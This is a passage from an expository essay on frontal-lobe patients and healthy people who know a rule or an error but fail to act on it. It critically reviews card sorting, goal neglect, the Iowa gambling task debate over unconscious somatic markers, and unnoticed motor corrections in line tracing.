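Zav. was a single, very ill patient. The tumour remaining after surgery was 7 centimetres long, and her whole left hemisphere was so swollen that it had pushed structures across to the right. She died about a day after the operation. Luria and colleagues thought that widespread damage exaggerates the effect of a local injury, making it easier to see, and they checked their observations against other patients with frontal damage. But widespread damage can also cause problems of its own, and they advised caution.

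### Hearing "incorrect" and carrying on

Konow and Pribram (1970), in *Error recognition and utilization produced by injury to the frontal cortex in man*, separated recognising an error from using it. The distinction is easy to miss because a patient who doesn't notice mistakes can get the same score as one who notices them but doesn't change course.

The best-known scores of this kind come from Brenda Milner, who studied patients in Montreal who had part of the brain removed to treat epilepsy. For *Effects of Different Brain Lesions on Card Sorting* (1963) she tested 71 patients before and after surgery, and another 23 long afterwards. In the test, as Kolb (2022) describes it in *Brenda Milner*, the patient has four cards on the table, with one red triangle on one and two green stars on another, for instance, and places each card from a pack of 128 in front of one of them. The patient can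 sort by colour, shape or number, but the examiner never explains the rule and says only "correct" or "incorrect". After ten correct cards in a row, the rule changes without warning. The test ends when the patient has completed six such runs or used up the pack.

| Part of the brain removed | Runs completed, before → after surgery | Errors, before → after surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsolateral frontal cortex (the upper outer surface) | 3.3 → 1.4 | 54.9 → 73.2 |
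| Orbitofrontal cortex (the underside) and temporal lobe | 5.3 → 4.9 | 24.7 → 27.6 |
| Areas further back | 4.5 → 4.6 | 39.8 → 31.0 |

The error totals exaggerate the contrast a little, because a patient who finishes early has fewer cards left to get wrong. Still, patients without part of the dorsolateral cortex heard "incorrect" about 73 times on average and seldom completed a second run. As a group, Milner's frontal patients had normal IQs.

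These patients presumably knew when they made a mistake, because the examiner told them each time. But their scores do not show whether they knew the right rule, since a patient can believe that sorting by colour is wrong without knowing what to try instead. Card sorting is therefore good evidence that frontal damage can make feedback less effective, but weak evidence that patients fail to act on a rule they know.

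Milner's maze test comes closer to that. Patients had to find an invisible path across a board of 100 nail heads by touching them with a stylus. A counter clicked loudly at each wrong step, and the patient was then supposed to go back one nail head. Diagonal moves were against the rules. Patients with frontal damage broke these rules far more often than anyone else. Patients with damage to the right temporal lobe made about as many wrong steps (about 260, against 245 for the frontal group and 92 for healthy people), but disregarding the instructions was apparently peculiar to frontal damage.

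### Goal neglect

Showing that someone knows a rule and can follow it but doesn't requires separate tests of the knowledge and the ability. John Duncan and his colleagues devised a task for this. *Intelligence and the frontal lobe* (Duncan, Emslie and colleagues, 1996) defines goal neglect as disregard of a requirement that a person has understood and remembered. *The central executive component of working memory*, a project report by Baddeley and Duncan from about five years earlier, details the task and the early results.

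In each trial, a screen shows thirteen pairs of letters or digits, one pair every 400 milliseconds, with the two characters side by side. At the start, the participant is told to watch either the left or the right, and to read aloud the letters on that side and ignore the digits. After the tenth pair, a plus or a minus sign appears briefly. A plus means watch the right from then on, and a minus means watch the left. Half the time, the sign requires a change of side.

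Baddeley and Duncan gave this task to 90 healthy adults. Most picked it up quickly, but 15 ignored the sign throughout the first 12 trials, and 14 of those stayed on the side where they had started. It's hard to attribute this to forgetting, because all 15 had explained the rule correctly before they began and could still state it afterwards, and two pieces of paper on the table showed which sign went with which side.

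They were not too slow to switch sides either. Before the next trials, the experimenter asked everyone to repeat the rule. After each trial, the experimenter also asked half of them which sign they had seen and whether they had responded correctly. Seven of the 15 then began to use the sign. In a later group of 41 people in their sixties, even those who had neglected the sign for longest responded correctly once the experimenter pointed out each mistake.

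Five of seven patients with head injuries mainly affecting the frontal lobes neglected the sign, compared with one in six of the healthy adults. The patient group was small, and the two groups differed in more than their frontal lobes. But the patients' behaviour was an extreme form of something healthy people also do, which makes it less likely that all such cases are by-products of a massive tumour.

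Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, gave three patients with traumatic head injuries two tests in which they had to divide 15 to 30 minutes among several fairly simple jobs. All three did badly, typically because they spent too long on one job. They scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two of them also did well on other tests of frontal function. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They concluded that the patients could not reactivate an intention after a delay unless something in front of them signalled it. Everyday life often provides no such signal, so a person with this problem might plan to stop reading at four o'clock to buy a present, be able to describe the plan all afternoon, and still be reading at six.

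### What happens after a mistake

Later researchers looked for such failures in groups of patients with more limited damage, and measured what people do in the seconds after an error. They often used the flanker task, in which a person presses a key to show which way the central arrow in a row points and ignores its neighbours. When the neighbours point the other way, people make mistakes that they usually notice.

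In *Dorsal Medial Prefrontal Cortex Plays a Necessary Role in Rapid Error Prediction in Humans*, Modirrousta and Fellows (2008) tested five patients with strokes affecting the inner surface of the frontal lobes, including the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, and 19 healthy people. The patients corrected 66 per cent of their errors, compared with 68 per cent for healthy people, and both groups slowed down after a mistake. But the patients took 709 milliseconds to make a correction, while healthy people took 223. In a separate memory task, the patients also seemed to lack early doubts about wrong answers. Healthy people were only "somewhat certain" of 70 per cent of their wrong answers, while patients were this unsure of 14 per cent. That comparison includes only three patients and four healthy people, because the others made too few mistakes.

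These patients did use their errors, but late. When asked to report errors by pressing another key, they reported 43 per cent of them, while healthy people reported 64 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, but only four patients did this version of the task, so a real loss of awareness could easily have gone undetected.

*Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling* (Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues, 2015) provides a cleaner separation. The study compared seven men with damage further forward in the cingulate cortex and in the neighbouring ventromedial cortex, seven men with damage outside the frontal lobes, and seven healthy men. After each response to the arrows, the participant said aloud whether it had been right or wrong. On a scale where 100 is perfect, both patient groups scored 97.7 at telling their errors from their correct responses, and the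 healthy men scored 99.0.

Scalp recordings showed a difference that these reports did not. Around the moment of the key press, the brain's electrical activity is normally more negative for an error than for a correct response. The gap was about 10 microvolts in both comparison groups and less than 2 in the frontal patients. The frontal patients also failed to become more accurate on the trial after a mistake, even though they knew they had made one. This accuracy result comes from six patients, because the seventh corrected every error immediately and could not be included. Correcting an error is also a way of using it, and a person can do that without becoming less likely to make another.

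Noticing errors may depend on a different region. *Error awareness and the insula*, a 2013 review, concludes that most studies connect conscious perception of errors with the anterior insula, which lies in the fold between the frontal and temporal lobes. In *Unity and Diversity of Frontal Lobe Functions*, Hans-Lukas Teuber (1972) proposed that the frontal lobes instead prepare the senses for the expected consequences of an action. Someone without that preparation might still discover a mistake by looking at the result, but would do so later, much like the slow correctors described by Modirrousta and Fellows.

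People also adjust after a difficult choice that they got right. Boschin, Brkic and colleagues (2016), in *Distinct Roles for the Anterior Cingulate and Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortices During Conflict Between Abstract Rules*, used a version of card sorting in which people matched items by colour or shape. In easy trials one item matched in both respects, while in conflict trials one item matched in colour and another in shape. Healthy people were about 4 per cent faster on a conflict trial if the previous trial had also involved conflict. Three patients with dorsolateral damage did not show this gain, while three with cingulate damage did not differ significantly from their controls. Monkeys with comparable damage showed the same pattern.

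The contrast between the two groups of patients is less secure than it sounds, because Boschin and colleagues used a one-sided test for the dorsolateral patients (p = 0.035) and a two-sided test for the cingulate patients (p = 0.197). A one-sided test would have given the cingulate patients a value of about 0.10, which would not show that they were unimpaired, and some earlier studies found that cingulate damage impairs this kind of adjustment. The experiment adds to the evidence that dorsolateral damage disrupts adjustment, but it did not measure whether anyone noticed the conflict, so it can't show that the patients were aware of the conflict and failed to use it.

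### Why knowing is not enough

The best evidence that awareness of a rule or an error is not sufficient for acting on it comes from the healthy people who neglected the sign and the patients of Maier and colleagues. Brass, Liefooghe and colleagues (2017), in *Following new task instructions*, call this gap a dissociation between knowing and doing. Whether awareness is necessary remains open, as it did with the obsessive-compulsive patients whose behaviour did not match what they knew. To show that it isn't, researchers would need people who act appropriately without it, such as patients who correct a movement without noticing the correction. Patients with ventromedial damage who keep choosing badly in gambling experiments don't show this, whatever they know about the odds.

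Goal-directed action also depends on wanting the outcome, and Zav. may not have cared whether she satisfied the investigators. No one gave her a devaluation test to find out what she would work for. Lack of interest is a less convincing explanation of goal neglect, because the people who ignored the plus and minus signs kept reading out letters at a demanding pace.

Poor working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, is a more serious candidate. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* (Roca, García and colleagues, 2017) lists it among the traits associated with goal neglect. Baddeley and Duncan found that extra instructions could increase neglect. They asked 38 people to respond to occasional dots while doing the letter task. Those who were told about the dots first missed an average of 3.2 early dots in the first block, compared with 6.6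 for those who were told about them last. According to *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities on goal neglect*, Duncan and colleagues explain such results with a "task model", a limited store of goals that people build from instructions. On this account, as instructions get more complicated, some goals drop out of the store or receive too little weight, even though the person can still recite them.

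This account explains how someone can know a rule and not follow it, so it supports the dissociation. It also rules out the simpler idea that the person has forgotten the rule.

Low general intelligence could also be responsible. Among the 90 healthy adults, neglect was almost certain in people who scored more than one standard deviation below average on the Culture Fair test, which consists of unfamiliar visual puzzles, and never occurred in people who scored more than one above. Duncan, Burgess and Emslie (1995) argue in *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* that whether frontal patients' normal IQs count against this explanation depends on how one measures intelligence. Three frontal patients with IQs between 126 and 130 on a standard battery scored 87, 99 and 109 on the Culture Fair test. The seven patients who did the letter task scored about 11 points below people matched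 to them for age, background and reading.

Such puzzles measure fluid intelligence, which accounts for some of the frontal failures better than others. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* summarises several studies of patients by María Roca and her colleagues. After they adjusted for fluid intelligence, patients no longer differed from healthy people at card sorting, but they were still worse at managing several tasks. That fits the three patients of Shallice and Burgess, who scored well on intelligence tests but could not divide their time. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory in Frontal Patients*, however, frontal patients remained worse than healthy people after adjustment at producing words to order and at the Stroop test, in which one names the colour of the ink and ignores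 the word.

Low fluid intelligence may not be an alternative to "knows the rule but doesn't act on it". Duncan and colleagues think fluid intelligence largely consists of the frontal lobes' ability to activate the requirements of a task. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* reports that the frontal and parietal regions where damage lowers fluid intelligence are also the ones that become more active as people receive new instructions. If Duncan and colleagues are right, the puzzles and the plus-sign task test the same ability, so a low score on one can't independently explain failure on the other.

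The most important explanation for the question of consciousness is that patients can recall the rule when asked but do not have it in mind when they act. Duncan and colleagues say that the neglected requirement seems to slip the person's mind. If so, the person was not aware of the rule when breaking it, and goal neglect shows only that being able to recall a rule is not enough to act on it.

Old rules can displace new ones. Roca and colleagues describe a 70-year-old man with frontotemporal dementia who spent a minute listing words beginning with "p" and then had to list animals. He named four, came to one that began with "p", and from then on gave "p" words that were not animals. A healthy lawyer of the same age did much the same.

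Some cases are hard to explain this way. Baddeley and Duncan mention a patient who was given scissors and string and told not to cut the string yet. He cut it, and when someone pointed this out, he kept cutting while saying that he knew he was not supposed to. Zav. announced a fist while raising a finger. Both patients said the right words as they acted, but this does not prove that the meaning of those words was guiding their attention, especially in Zav.'s case, because Zav. echoed so much. The patients of Maier and colleagues are stronger counterexamples, because they accurately judged each response within a couple of seconds of making it. However, they might have stopped thinking about an error by the time the next arrows appeared.

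Asking people just before they act what they have in mind, to check whether they are thinking of the rule, may remind them of it. In the letter task, questions about the sign were among the prompts that led people to start using it.

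## The Iowa gambling task: choosing well before knowing why

People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, often make poor decisions in everyday life although they do well on tests of memory, language and intelligence. In the 1990s, neurologists at the University of Iowa designed a card game to reproduce this problem in the lab. Some patients worked out which cards were bad but kept choosing them, much like the frontal patients who could state a rule but didn't follow it. Healthy players, by contrast, seemed to start choosing good cards before they could say which ones were good. If so, people can learn from consequences without contingency awareness, the conscious knowledge of which actions lead to which outcomes. This finding made the game famous, but later experiments have undermined most of the evidence for it.

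### Four decks of cards

The player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and takes cards one at a time from any of four decks, trying to win as much as possible. Every card pays something, and some cards also carry a loss. The game ends after 100 cards, but nobody tells the player this. *Metacognitive Sensitivity on the Iowa Gambling Task Reveals Awareness* (Zapata, Comay and colleagues, 2025) gives the traditional payoffs.

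| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in ten cards | Result over ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $25 to $75 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

On average, a card from deck B is worth 100 − (0.1 × 1,250) = −$25, and a card from deck D is worth 50 − (0.1 × 250) = +$25. At these rates, a player who took all 100 cards from B would lose $2,500, more than the loan.

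The order of the cards matters too. Deck B pays $100 nine times in a row before its first loss. After nine cards its average is +$100, and after ten it is (1,000 − 1,250) / 10 = −$25. A player who likes deck B early in the game is therefore responding sensibly to all of its results so far.

Players see the cards, know that they are choosing and watch every win and loss, but they may not know which decks pay in the long run. The game also has no devaluation test, so a good player could be relying on knowledge of what each deck pays or merely on a stored value for each deck.

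### Sweating before a bad card

*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1997) compared ten healthy people with six patients who had ventromedial damage. The researchers interrupted the game after 20 cards and then after every ten, and asked players for everything they knew about the game and how they felt about it. Electrodes measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly and is a common index of emotional arousal.

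Bechara and colleagues used the answers to divide the game into periods. In the "pre-hunch" period, which began at about card 10, players had suffered some losses but said they had no idea what was going on. By about card 50, all ten healthy players had a hunch that decks A and B were riskier. By about card 80, seven of them had reached the "conceptual" period, in which they could explain why.

Healthy players began to sweat more in the five seconds before they took a card from a bad deck. According to Bechara and colleagues, this response and a preference for the good decks both appeared in the pre-hunch period. The three healthy players who never reached the conceptual period also chose well. The patients responded to wins and losses after turning a card but never developed the response beforehand. Some eventually identified the bad decks but still chose from them.

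One explanation is Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that experience attaches emotional reactions to the outcomes a person expects from each option. When the person considers an option again, the body, or the brain's representation of the body, partly reproduces the reaction, which acts as a warning or an encouragement. The person may notice the reaction as a gut feeling or not notice it at all.

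For the card game, the hypothesis implies that unconscious signals steer healthy players towards the good decks before they know which decks are good, and that knowledge without such signals is not enough to ensure good choices. Either claim could be true without the other, and only the first would show that people can act on consequences without contingency awareness.

The original evidence for that claim was weak, because in the pre-hunch period neither the healthy players' preference for the good decks nor the difference in their skin responses was statistically significant.

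### Asking better questions

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that Bechara and colleagues had asked questions too vague to bring out what players knew. They had 20 students play with the original questions and another 20 with a detailed questionnaire. In the detailed version, players rated each deck and estimated their average net result from it, how much it paid, how often it lost and the average loss. They also said which deck they would choose if they could use only one for the rest of the game.

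Maia and McClelland used the estimates to calculate what each deck was worth according to a player's beliefs. Suppose a player thinks deck B pays $100 and loses $900 once in ten cards, while deck D pays $50 and loses $200 once in ten. These beliefs make B worth 100 − 90 = $10 a card and D worth 50 − 20 = $30. The player has underestimated both losses and wrongly thinks B makes money, but still knows enough to prefer D.

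Maia and McClelland distinguished players who had no conscious preference for a good deck, players who preferred one but could not justify it, and players who preferred one and could describe outcomes that would justify it. They counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks with the best average results for that player so far, which avoids penalising people for liking deck B during its winning run.

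Most players showed knowledge on every measure from the first set of questions, after 20 cards. Knowledge was, if anything, more common than good choices. Nearly everyone who was choosing well when questioned could name one of the best decks, and nearly all of them gave figures that supported the choice. One exception was a student who had a second $1,250 loss and then spread the last 70 choices almost evenly over the four decks. Another gave figures that pointed to the wrong decks, but her comments showed knowledge that could have guided her.

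The test always counted two of the four decks as best, so a blind guess would be right half the time. A majority of correct answers at card 20 is therefore weak evidence of knowledge. The answers of players who chose well are more persuasive, because about half of these players would have answered wrongly if they had been guessing. Even so, some may have just named the deck they had been choosing, whatever had led them to it.

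Maia and McClelland don't claim to have shown that conscious knowledge produced the choices. They point out that the same knowledge could produce both a player's answers and, by a separate route, the player's choices. In *Is knowing always feeling?*, a commentary on the study, Sanfey and Cohen likewise distinguish showing that conscious knowledge could guide the choices from showing that it does. The study therefore leaves open whether players need awareness to choose well, but it removes the main reason for thinking they had done so without it.

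The students who got the original questions did much the same as the healthy players in 1997, and they chose well before most of them could fully explain the game. They took an average of about 59 of their 100 cards from the good decks, compared with 64 for the students who got the questionnaire, but the difference was not significant. Even so, the students who got the original questions appeared to know much less than the other group.

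### What the sweating means

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues accepted in their 2005 reply, *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, that players know more than open questions reveal. They argued that this does not harm their hypothesis, which concerns whether an emotional signal is present, not how much the player knows. That describes the general hypothesis fairly. But the 1997 study had concluded that unconscious biases guide behaviour before conscious knowledge does, and the reply does little to restore the evidence for that conclusion.

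Bechara and colleagues also objected that the skin responses started too early for conscious knowledge to have caused them. Maia and McClelland replied with a further analysis of their data, which showed that at least 80 per cent of their players knew by card 50 that the $50 decks were the good ones. The 1997 study had no significant evidence of different skin responses before that point, so the players could have been sweating because they knew they were about to take a risk.

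It is also unclear whether sweating indicates a bad deck. In the original game, the bad decks have both the worst and the most variable payoffs. Tomb and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the good decks varied most. Players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks and still preferred them. Bechara and the Damasios suggested that sweating was a warning in the original game and an encouragement in the new one. That is possible, but players would then need some other signal to tell a warning from an encouragement, and Maia and McClelland note that the Iowa group had not found one.

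Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured knowledge and skin conductance together in 32 people who played for real money. Half got the original questions and the rest got the detailed questionnaire. Most players knew enough to guide their choices after about 40 cards. They had a significant preference for the good decks only after they showed this knowledge. The few who never showed it never developed a clear preference.

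Many players' estimates were badly wrong. At the end of the game, some still thought the bad decks made money on average, and most ratings were negative even for the good decks. But as a group, players rated the good decks (C and D) above the bad ones (A and B), and a player needs only that ranking to choose well.

Fernie and Tunney found that skin responses before a choice did not differ significantly between good and bad decks at any stage. This is evidence against an early warning signal, but it is not conclusive, because the response was also missing in players who knew which decks were bad. Before players showed any knowledge, losses from the bad decks did produce larger skin responses than losses from the good decks, though only in players who later showed knowledge. Emotional reactions to losses may therefore help people learn about the decks, even if no unconscious warning steers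 their choices.

The earlier studies that Fernie and Tunney review don't settle the matter. In one by Gutbrod and colleagues, healthy people chose well long before their skin responses differed between the decks, so they apparently didn't need the signal. Guillaume and colleagues found that people with larger differences in their skin responses played better, as did people with more accurate knowledge, but the two measures were not correlated. Bodily signals and knowledge may therefore contribute separately. However, Guillaume and colleagues asked about knowledge only at the end of the game, so they couldn't tell which had come first.

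### Betting on the choice

A detailed questionnaire might teach players to think about the decks in ways they otherwise wouldn't. To avoid this, Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007, *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness*) had players bet on each choice before they saw its result. They took high bets on good decks as the sign of awareness.

The results depended on which questions the experimenters asked alongside the bets. According to the summary in *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making* (Wang, Krajbich and colleagues, 2012), players who got the 1997 questions started making good choices before they started making good bets, while players who got Maia and McClelland's questionnaire developed both together. Persaud (2009) concludes in *Post-decision wagering* that questions can change the state they are meant to measure.

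Fernie and Tunney also point out that the questionnaire made good betting start earlier but didn't change when players began to prefer the good decks. This is the best evidence that unconscious learning guides the choices, because it is hard to see how the choices could depend on awareness if they stay the same when awareness comes earlier or later.

The argument depends on low bets reflecting a lack of awareness, but they may only reflect caution. Suppose a player is 60 per cent sure of winning, and a bet of w dollars wins or loses w. The average gain is 0.6w − 0.4w = 0.2w, so a larger bet is better. If losing a dollar feels twice as bad as winning one feels good, the same bet is worth 0.6w − (0.4 × 2w) = −0.2w, and the player should bet as little as possible. This player would have to be more than two-thirds sure before betting high. The questionnaire could have raised cautious players'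 confidence just above two-thirds, in which case they already had a conscious hunch when they were betting low.

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how much of the effect comes from caution. They told 36 students what the possible payoffs were, but not which deck had which. Once a student had chosen a good deck six to eight times in a row, the researchers moved the payoffs to different decks, so each student could learn the task many times instead of once, as in the original game. The students again began choosing good decks before they began betting high. They also bet on gambles with known odds in a separate task, which showed how cautious each student was. Caution explained some of the low bets but not all.

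Wang and colleagues take this as support for the view that people can choose well without full awareness of the basis for their choices. The word "full" matters because the students probably had some idea of which deck they favoured, since they kept picking it even though its position on the screen changed on every trial. They were told to bet low while exploring and high once they noticed a good deck, so their low bets may show that they were not yet convinced it was good.

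### Confidence ratings

Zapata and colleagues replaced bets with confidence ratings so that players' caution about money would not affect the measure. Players rated each choice from 1 (not sure at all) to 4 (completely sure) before seeing the result. For each block of 20 cards, they then calculated how well the ratings separated good choices from bad ones. The score is the chance that a randomly picked good choice got a higher rating than a randomly picked bad one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the player was no more confident about good choices than about bad ones. Being confident in general does not raise the score, because it depends only on how the ratings of good and bad choices compare.

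In an online experiment with 44 people and a preregistered laboratory replication with 47, players whose confidence better distinguished the decks also chose better. The relation was significant in every block except the second, where it was close to significant in the replication. Few players chose well without a confidence score above 0.5. More had a good score but chose badly, particularly in the online experiment. Zapata and colleagues conclude that awareness is necessary but not sufficient for playing well.

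Their data do not support such a strong conclusion. On average, the players did no better than chance in any block of either experiment, so there was little good play to explain. Zapata and colleagues also acknowledge that performance can influence this kind of confidence score.

The two scores could be correlated even among players who know nothing about the payoffs. If each player liked one deck for no good reason and felt surest when choosing it, those who liked deck C would make many good choices and feel confident about them, scoring high on both measures, while those who liked deck B would score low on both. The relation was already strong in the first 20 cards, when players knew little about the decks, as this explanation would predict. The experiments show that people tend to feel confident about the decks they prefer, but not that the confidence has to come before the preference.

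On the healthy players, then, the critics have the stronger case. After nearly three decades, nobody has convincingly shown that people choose well in this game before they have any conscious idea of which decks are good, and a literature review by Zapata and colleagues reaches the same conclusion. Nobody has shown that the conscious idea is necessary either. Maia and McClelland proposed giving players a second task that keeps working memory busy. If unconscious knowledge can guide the choices, players should still choose almost as well.

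### Why the patients lose

The claim that knowledge is not enough for choosing well rests on evidence from the patients, and Bechara and colleagues regard work with patients as the main support for the somatic marker hypothesis. They ask why, if sweating merely reflects knowledge, patients who know which decks are bad don't sweat before choosing them. Maia and McClelland had already suggested a possible answer in 2004: the damage may have cut the connections from knowledge to both the sweating and the choices. The lack of sweating would then be a second effect of the damage and not the reason the patients choose badly.

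Their explanation of the bad choices starts with the order of the cards. The $100 decks are profitable at first, so every player has to give up an early preference for them. Ventromedial patients may be unable to do this, a problem known as a reversal learning deficit. Rolls and colleagues tested for it with a simple touch-screen game. Patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes gained a point for touching one pattern and lost a point for touching another. When the experimenters reversed the rule, the patients could report the change but didn't adapt to it. Fellows and Farah later found that patients with damage confined to the ventromedial area learned the first rule of a similar task normally and had trouble only after the reversal.

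Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, then applied the idea to the card game. They rearranged the cards within each deck so that the $100 decks no longer looked better at the start, and changed nothing else. With the new order, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people.

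This result is difficult for several theories to explain. If the patients lacked the emotional signals that good choices require, they should have done badly in the rearranged game too. The rearranged decks had the same rewards, losses and risks as the original ones, so the result also counts against other explanations that Sanfey and Cohen list, including an excessive attraction to large rewards, a weak response to losses and a taste for risk. Bechara and colleagues cite a model in which the patients go by the most recent outcome. Under that model, deck B would be attractive in both games, since nine of its ten cards are straightforward wins before and after rearrangement.

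One of Bechara and colleagues' two answers to the reversal explanation was that many ventromedial patients do very well at card sorting, which requires abandoning a rule that used to work. Maia and McClelland responded that switching from sorting by colour to sorting by shape is a different ability from learning that a particular deck or pattern has become a bad choice. Damage to the outer side of the frontal lobes disrupts the rule change, while ventromedial damage disrupts the reversal.

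The other answer was that reversal itself depends on somatic markers, because a person needs an emotional signal to stop. The rearranged game does not rule out this narrower version of the hypothesis. Maia and McClelland think it unlikely, because the ventromedial cortex also connects directly to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps to select actions. Damage to the parts of the striatum that receive these connections also impairs reversal. The cortex could therefore change a choice without first producing a reaction in the body.

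Both sides accept that the patients could describe the change and still fail to act on it. According to the reversal explanation, their knowledge stops guiding their choices when it conflicts with a preference they have already learned. To test whether an emotional signal normally resolves that conflict, researchers would need patients who have lost the bodily reactions but can still reverse a preference, or patients with the opposite pattern. In 2005, Maia and McClelland knew of no such separation within the ventromedial cortex. Animal research had found a similar one in the amygdala, where one region produces bodily and reflex reactions and another controls actions that earn rewards.

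## Prefrontal patients who correct a movement without noticing

The frontal patients described so far knew something and failed to act on it. In a tracing experiment, patients did the opposite, moving their hands to cancel out a distortion that most of them had not noticed. This is more direct evidence on whether acting on consequences requires awareness, because the correct behaviour occurred without awareness of the distortion. But the patients could see the line they were drawing and knew it was supposed to be straight, so they lacked only a narrow kind of awareness.

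### Drawing a straight line with a hidden hand

The subject holds a stylus on a graphics tablet and draws a line straight ahead. A mirror hides the hand and shows a computer-generated line that follows the stylus's movements. On some trials the computer tilts this line. If it tilts the line 10 degrees to the right, the subject has to move 10 degrees to the left to make the visible line go straight ahead. By the end of a 20-centimetre line, the hand is about 3.5 centimetres to the left of where it appears to be.

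Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited conscious monitoring of motor performance in normal subjects*, gave this task to healthy people, with tilts of 2 to 10 degrees in either direction. The subjects consistently moved their hand in the opposite direction to the tilt. When asked after each trial which way their hand had gone, they greatly underestimated how far it had strayed, and nine of the 13 got the direction wrong. They also did poorly in a second session, when they answered by drawing a line with their eyes closed, so the problem wasn't just putting a direction into words.

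These corrections are guided by consequences in a modest sense, because the hand's effect on the line changes how the hand moves next. The subjects were unaware of part of their action, but they were aware of its outcome. They took their goal from the instructions, and the experiment had no equivalent of a devaluation test. It therefore concerns how people carry out an action they have already chosen, not how they choose one.

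### A tilt that grows

In 2001, Andrea Slachevsky and her colleagues gave a version of the task to 15 patients with frontal lobe damage and 15 matched healthy people. Without telling the subjects, they had the computer tilt the line to the right, by an angle that grew gradually from 2 to 42 degrees. They measured how well each subject compensated by the area between the line the subject traced and the line that would have cancelled the tilt exactly. They measured awareness by the size of the tilt when the subject first reported feeling that the visible line was not the one they were tracing.

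Patients and healthy people compensated equally well up to a tilt of 24 degrees. At that tilt, 14 of the 15 healthy people were aware of a conflict, but only three of the 15 patients were. Chance would produce a difference this large only about once in 9,000 experiments. As the tilt grew further, the unaware patients' performance became significantly more variable.

Slachevsky and her colleagues concluded that the prefrontal cortex is necessary for consciously monitoring an action but not for adjusting it to what one sees and feels. The first half of the experiment supports this well. The later variability suggests that awareness helps with large corrections, but the frontal damage could have caused both the unawareness and the variability.

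### When the line appears late

A second experiment made unnoticed correction harder. Slachevsky, Pillon and colleagues (2003), in *The prefrontal cortex and conscious monitoring of action*, tested 20 patients with frontal damage and 18 healthy people with a constant 24-degree rightward tilt. A mask hid the first two-thirds of the line. The researchers counted the attempts each subject needed before they could say which way they had to steer.

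Some patients worked this out as quickly as healthy people, some took longer, and some still couldn't say after the last attempt. The first group also traced as well as healthy people. The other two groups traced very badly, although in 2001 largely unaware patients had coped with tilts of up to 24 degrees.

A short calculation suggests why hiding the line matters. If the whole line is visible and the hand repeatedly turns back by half of the error on the screen, an error of 24 degrees shrinks to 12, 6, 3 and then 1.5 degrees. By then the hand is heading 22.5 degrees to the left, but the procedure uses only the visible error, not the hand's direction. If the first two-thirds of a 20-centimetre line is hidden and the hand sets off straight ahead, the line is already more than 5 centimetres off course when it comes into view. To do much better, the subject has to aim left from the start, and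 knowing the strategy obviously helps with that.

An unconscious process could also shift the starting direction a little after each bad attempt. If the patients had such a process, it wasn't enough. Besides the mask, the two experiments differed in the tilt, which grew gradually in the first and stayed the same in the second. A gradual tilt produces small errors that are easy to correct but also easy to miss.

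The second experiment doesn't show that knowing the strategy improved the tracing either. The three groups of patients differed in how severe their general problems with planning and control were, particularly in how far their surroundings dictated their behaviour. Severe damage might have prevented some patients both from finding the strategy and from using it. Telling them to steer left would test this. If they then traced well, they had lacked only the knowledge. If they repeated the instruction but still steered straight ahead, they would resemble Zav., who could recite a rule she didn't follow.

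### Fast correction and slow noticing

*Modulation of Motor Awareness* describes a widely used explanation of such corrections, proposed by Blakemore and colleagues. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also uses a copy of the command to predict what the movement will feel and look like, then compares the prediction with the feedback. *Motor equivalence in motor awareness* (Fasola, Betka and colleagues, 2026) explains that, on this account, the brain uses the comparison to correct small errors automatically, while people may notice larger errors and correct them deliberately.

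Blakemore and colleagues also proposed that while a movement is going as predicted, people are aware mostly of the prediction and not of what their limbs are doing. That would explain why Fourneret and Jeannerod's subjects, who had set out to draw a straight line, thought their hands had moved much straighter than they had.

People can correct a reach before they notice that the target has moved, or without noticing at all. Goodale and colleagues sometimes moved a target by several degrees while a person's eyes were moving, and people redirected their hand to the new position without noticing the jump. When Castiello and colleagues moved a target noticeably, people became aware of the change more than 200 milliseconds after their hand had begun to correct, so awareness of the jump could not have started the correction.

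Deliberate corrections also seem to behave differently from automatic ones. In a tracking task in *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation*, people could not tell a 20-degree rotation from no rotation, although it changed their movements. They noticed a 60-degree rotation. When the experimenters removed the rotation halfway through a movement, only the 60-degree one had an after-effect. This fits the idea that people had adopted a conscious strategy and needed time to drop it, but a larger rotation could also leave a larger after-effect for other reasons.

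No fixed angle separates the corrections people notice from those they don't. In a study by Fasola and colleagues, healthy people noticed half the deviations at about 27 degrees when moving a joystick and 22 degrees when leaning with the whole body. In earlier studies, the largest deviation people accepted as their own movement ranged from 6.5 to 15 degrees. Adding a difficult second task involving the names and colours of words did not make people miss more deviations, and if anything they noticed slightly smaller ones. This counts against the simplest explanation of the patients' unawareness, that drawing the line left them too little attention to notice anything else.

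### Unaware, or unsure?

In the 2001 experiment, subjects counted as aware only after they expressed a feeling of conflict, so a patient who vaguely sensed that something was wrong but said nothing would have counted as unaware. This is a serious possibility because frontal damage can make people passive.

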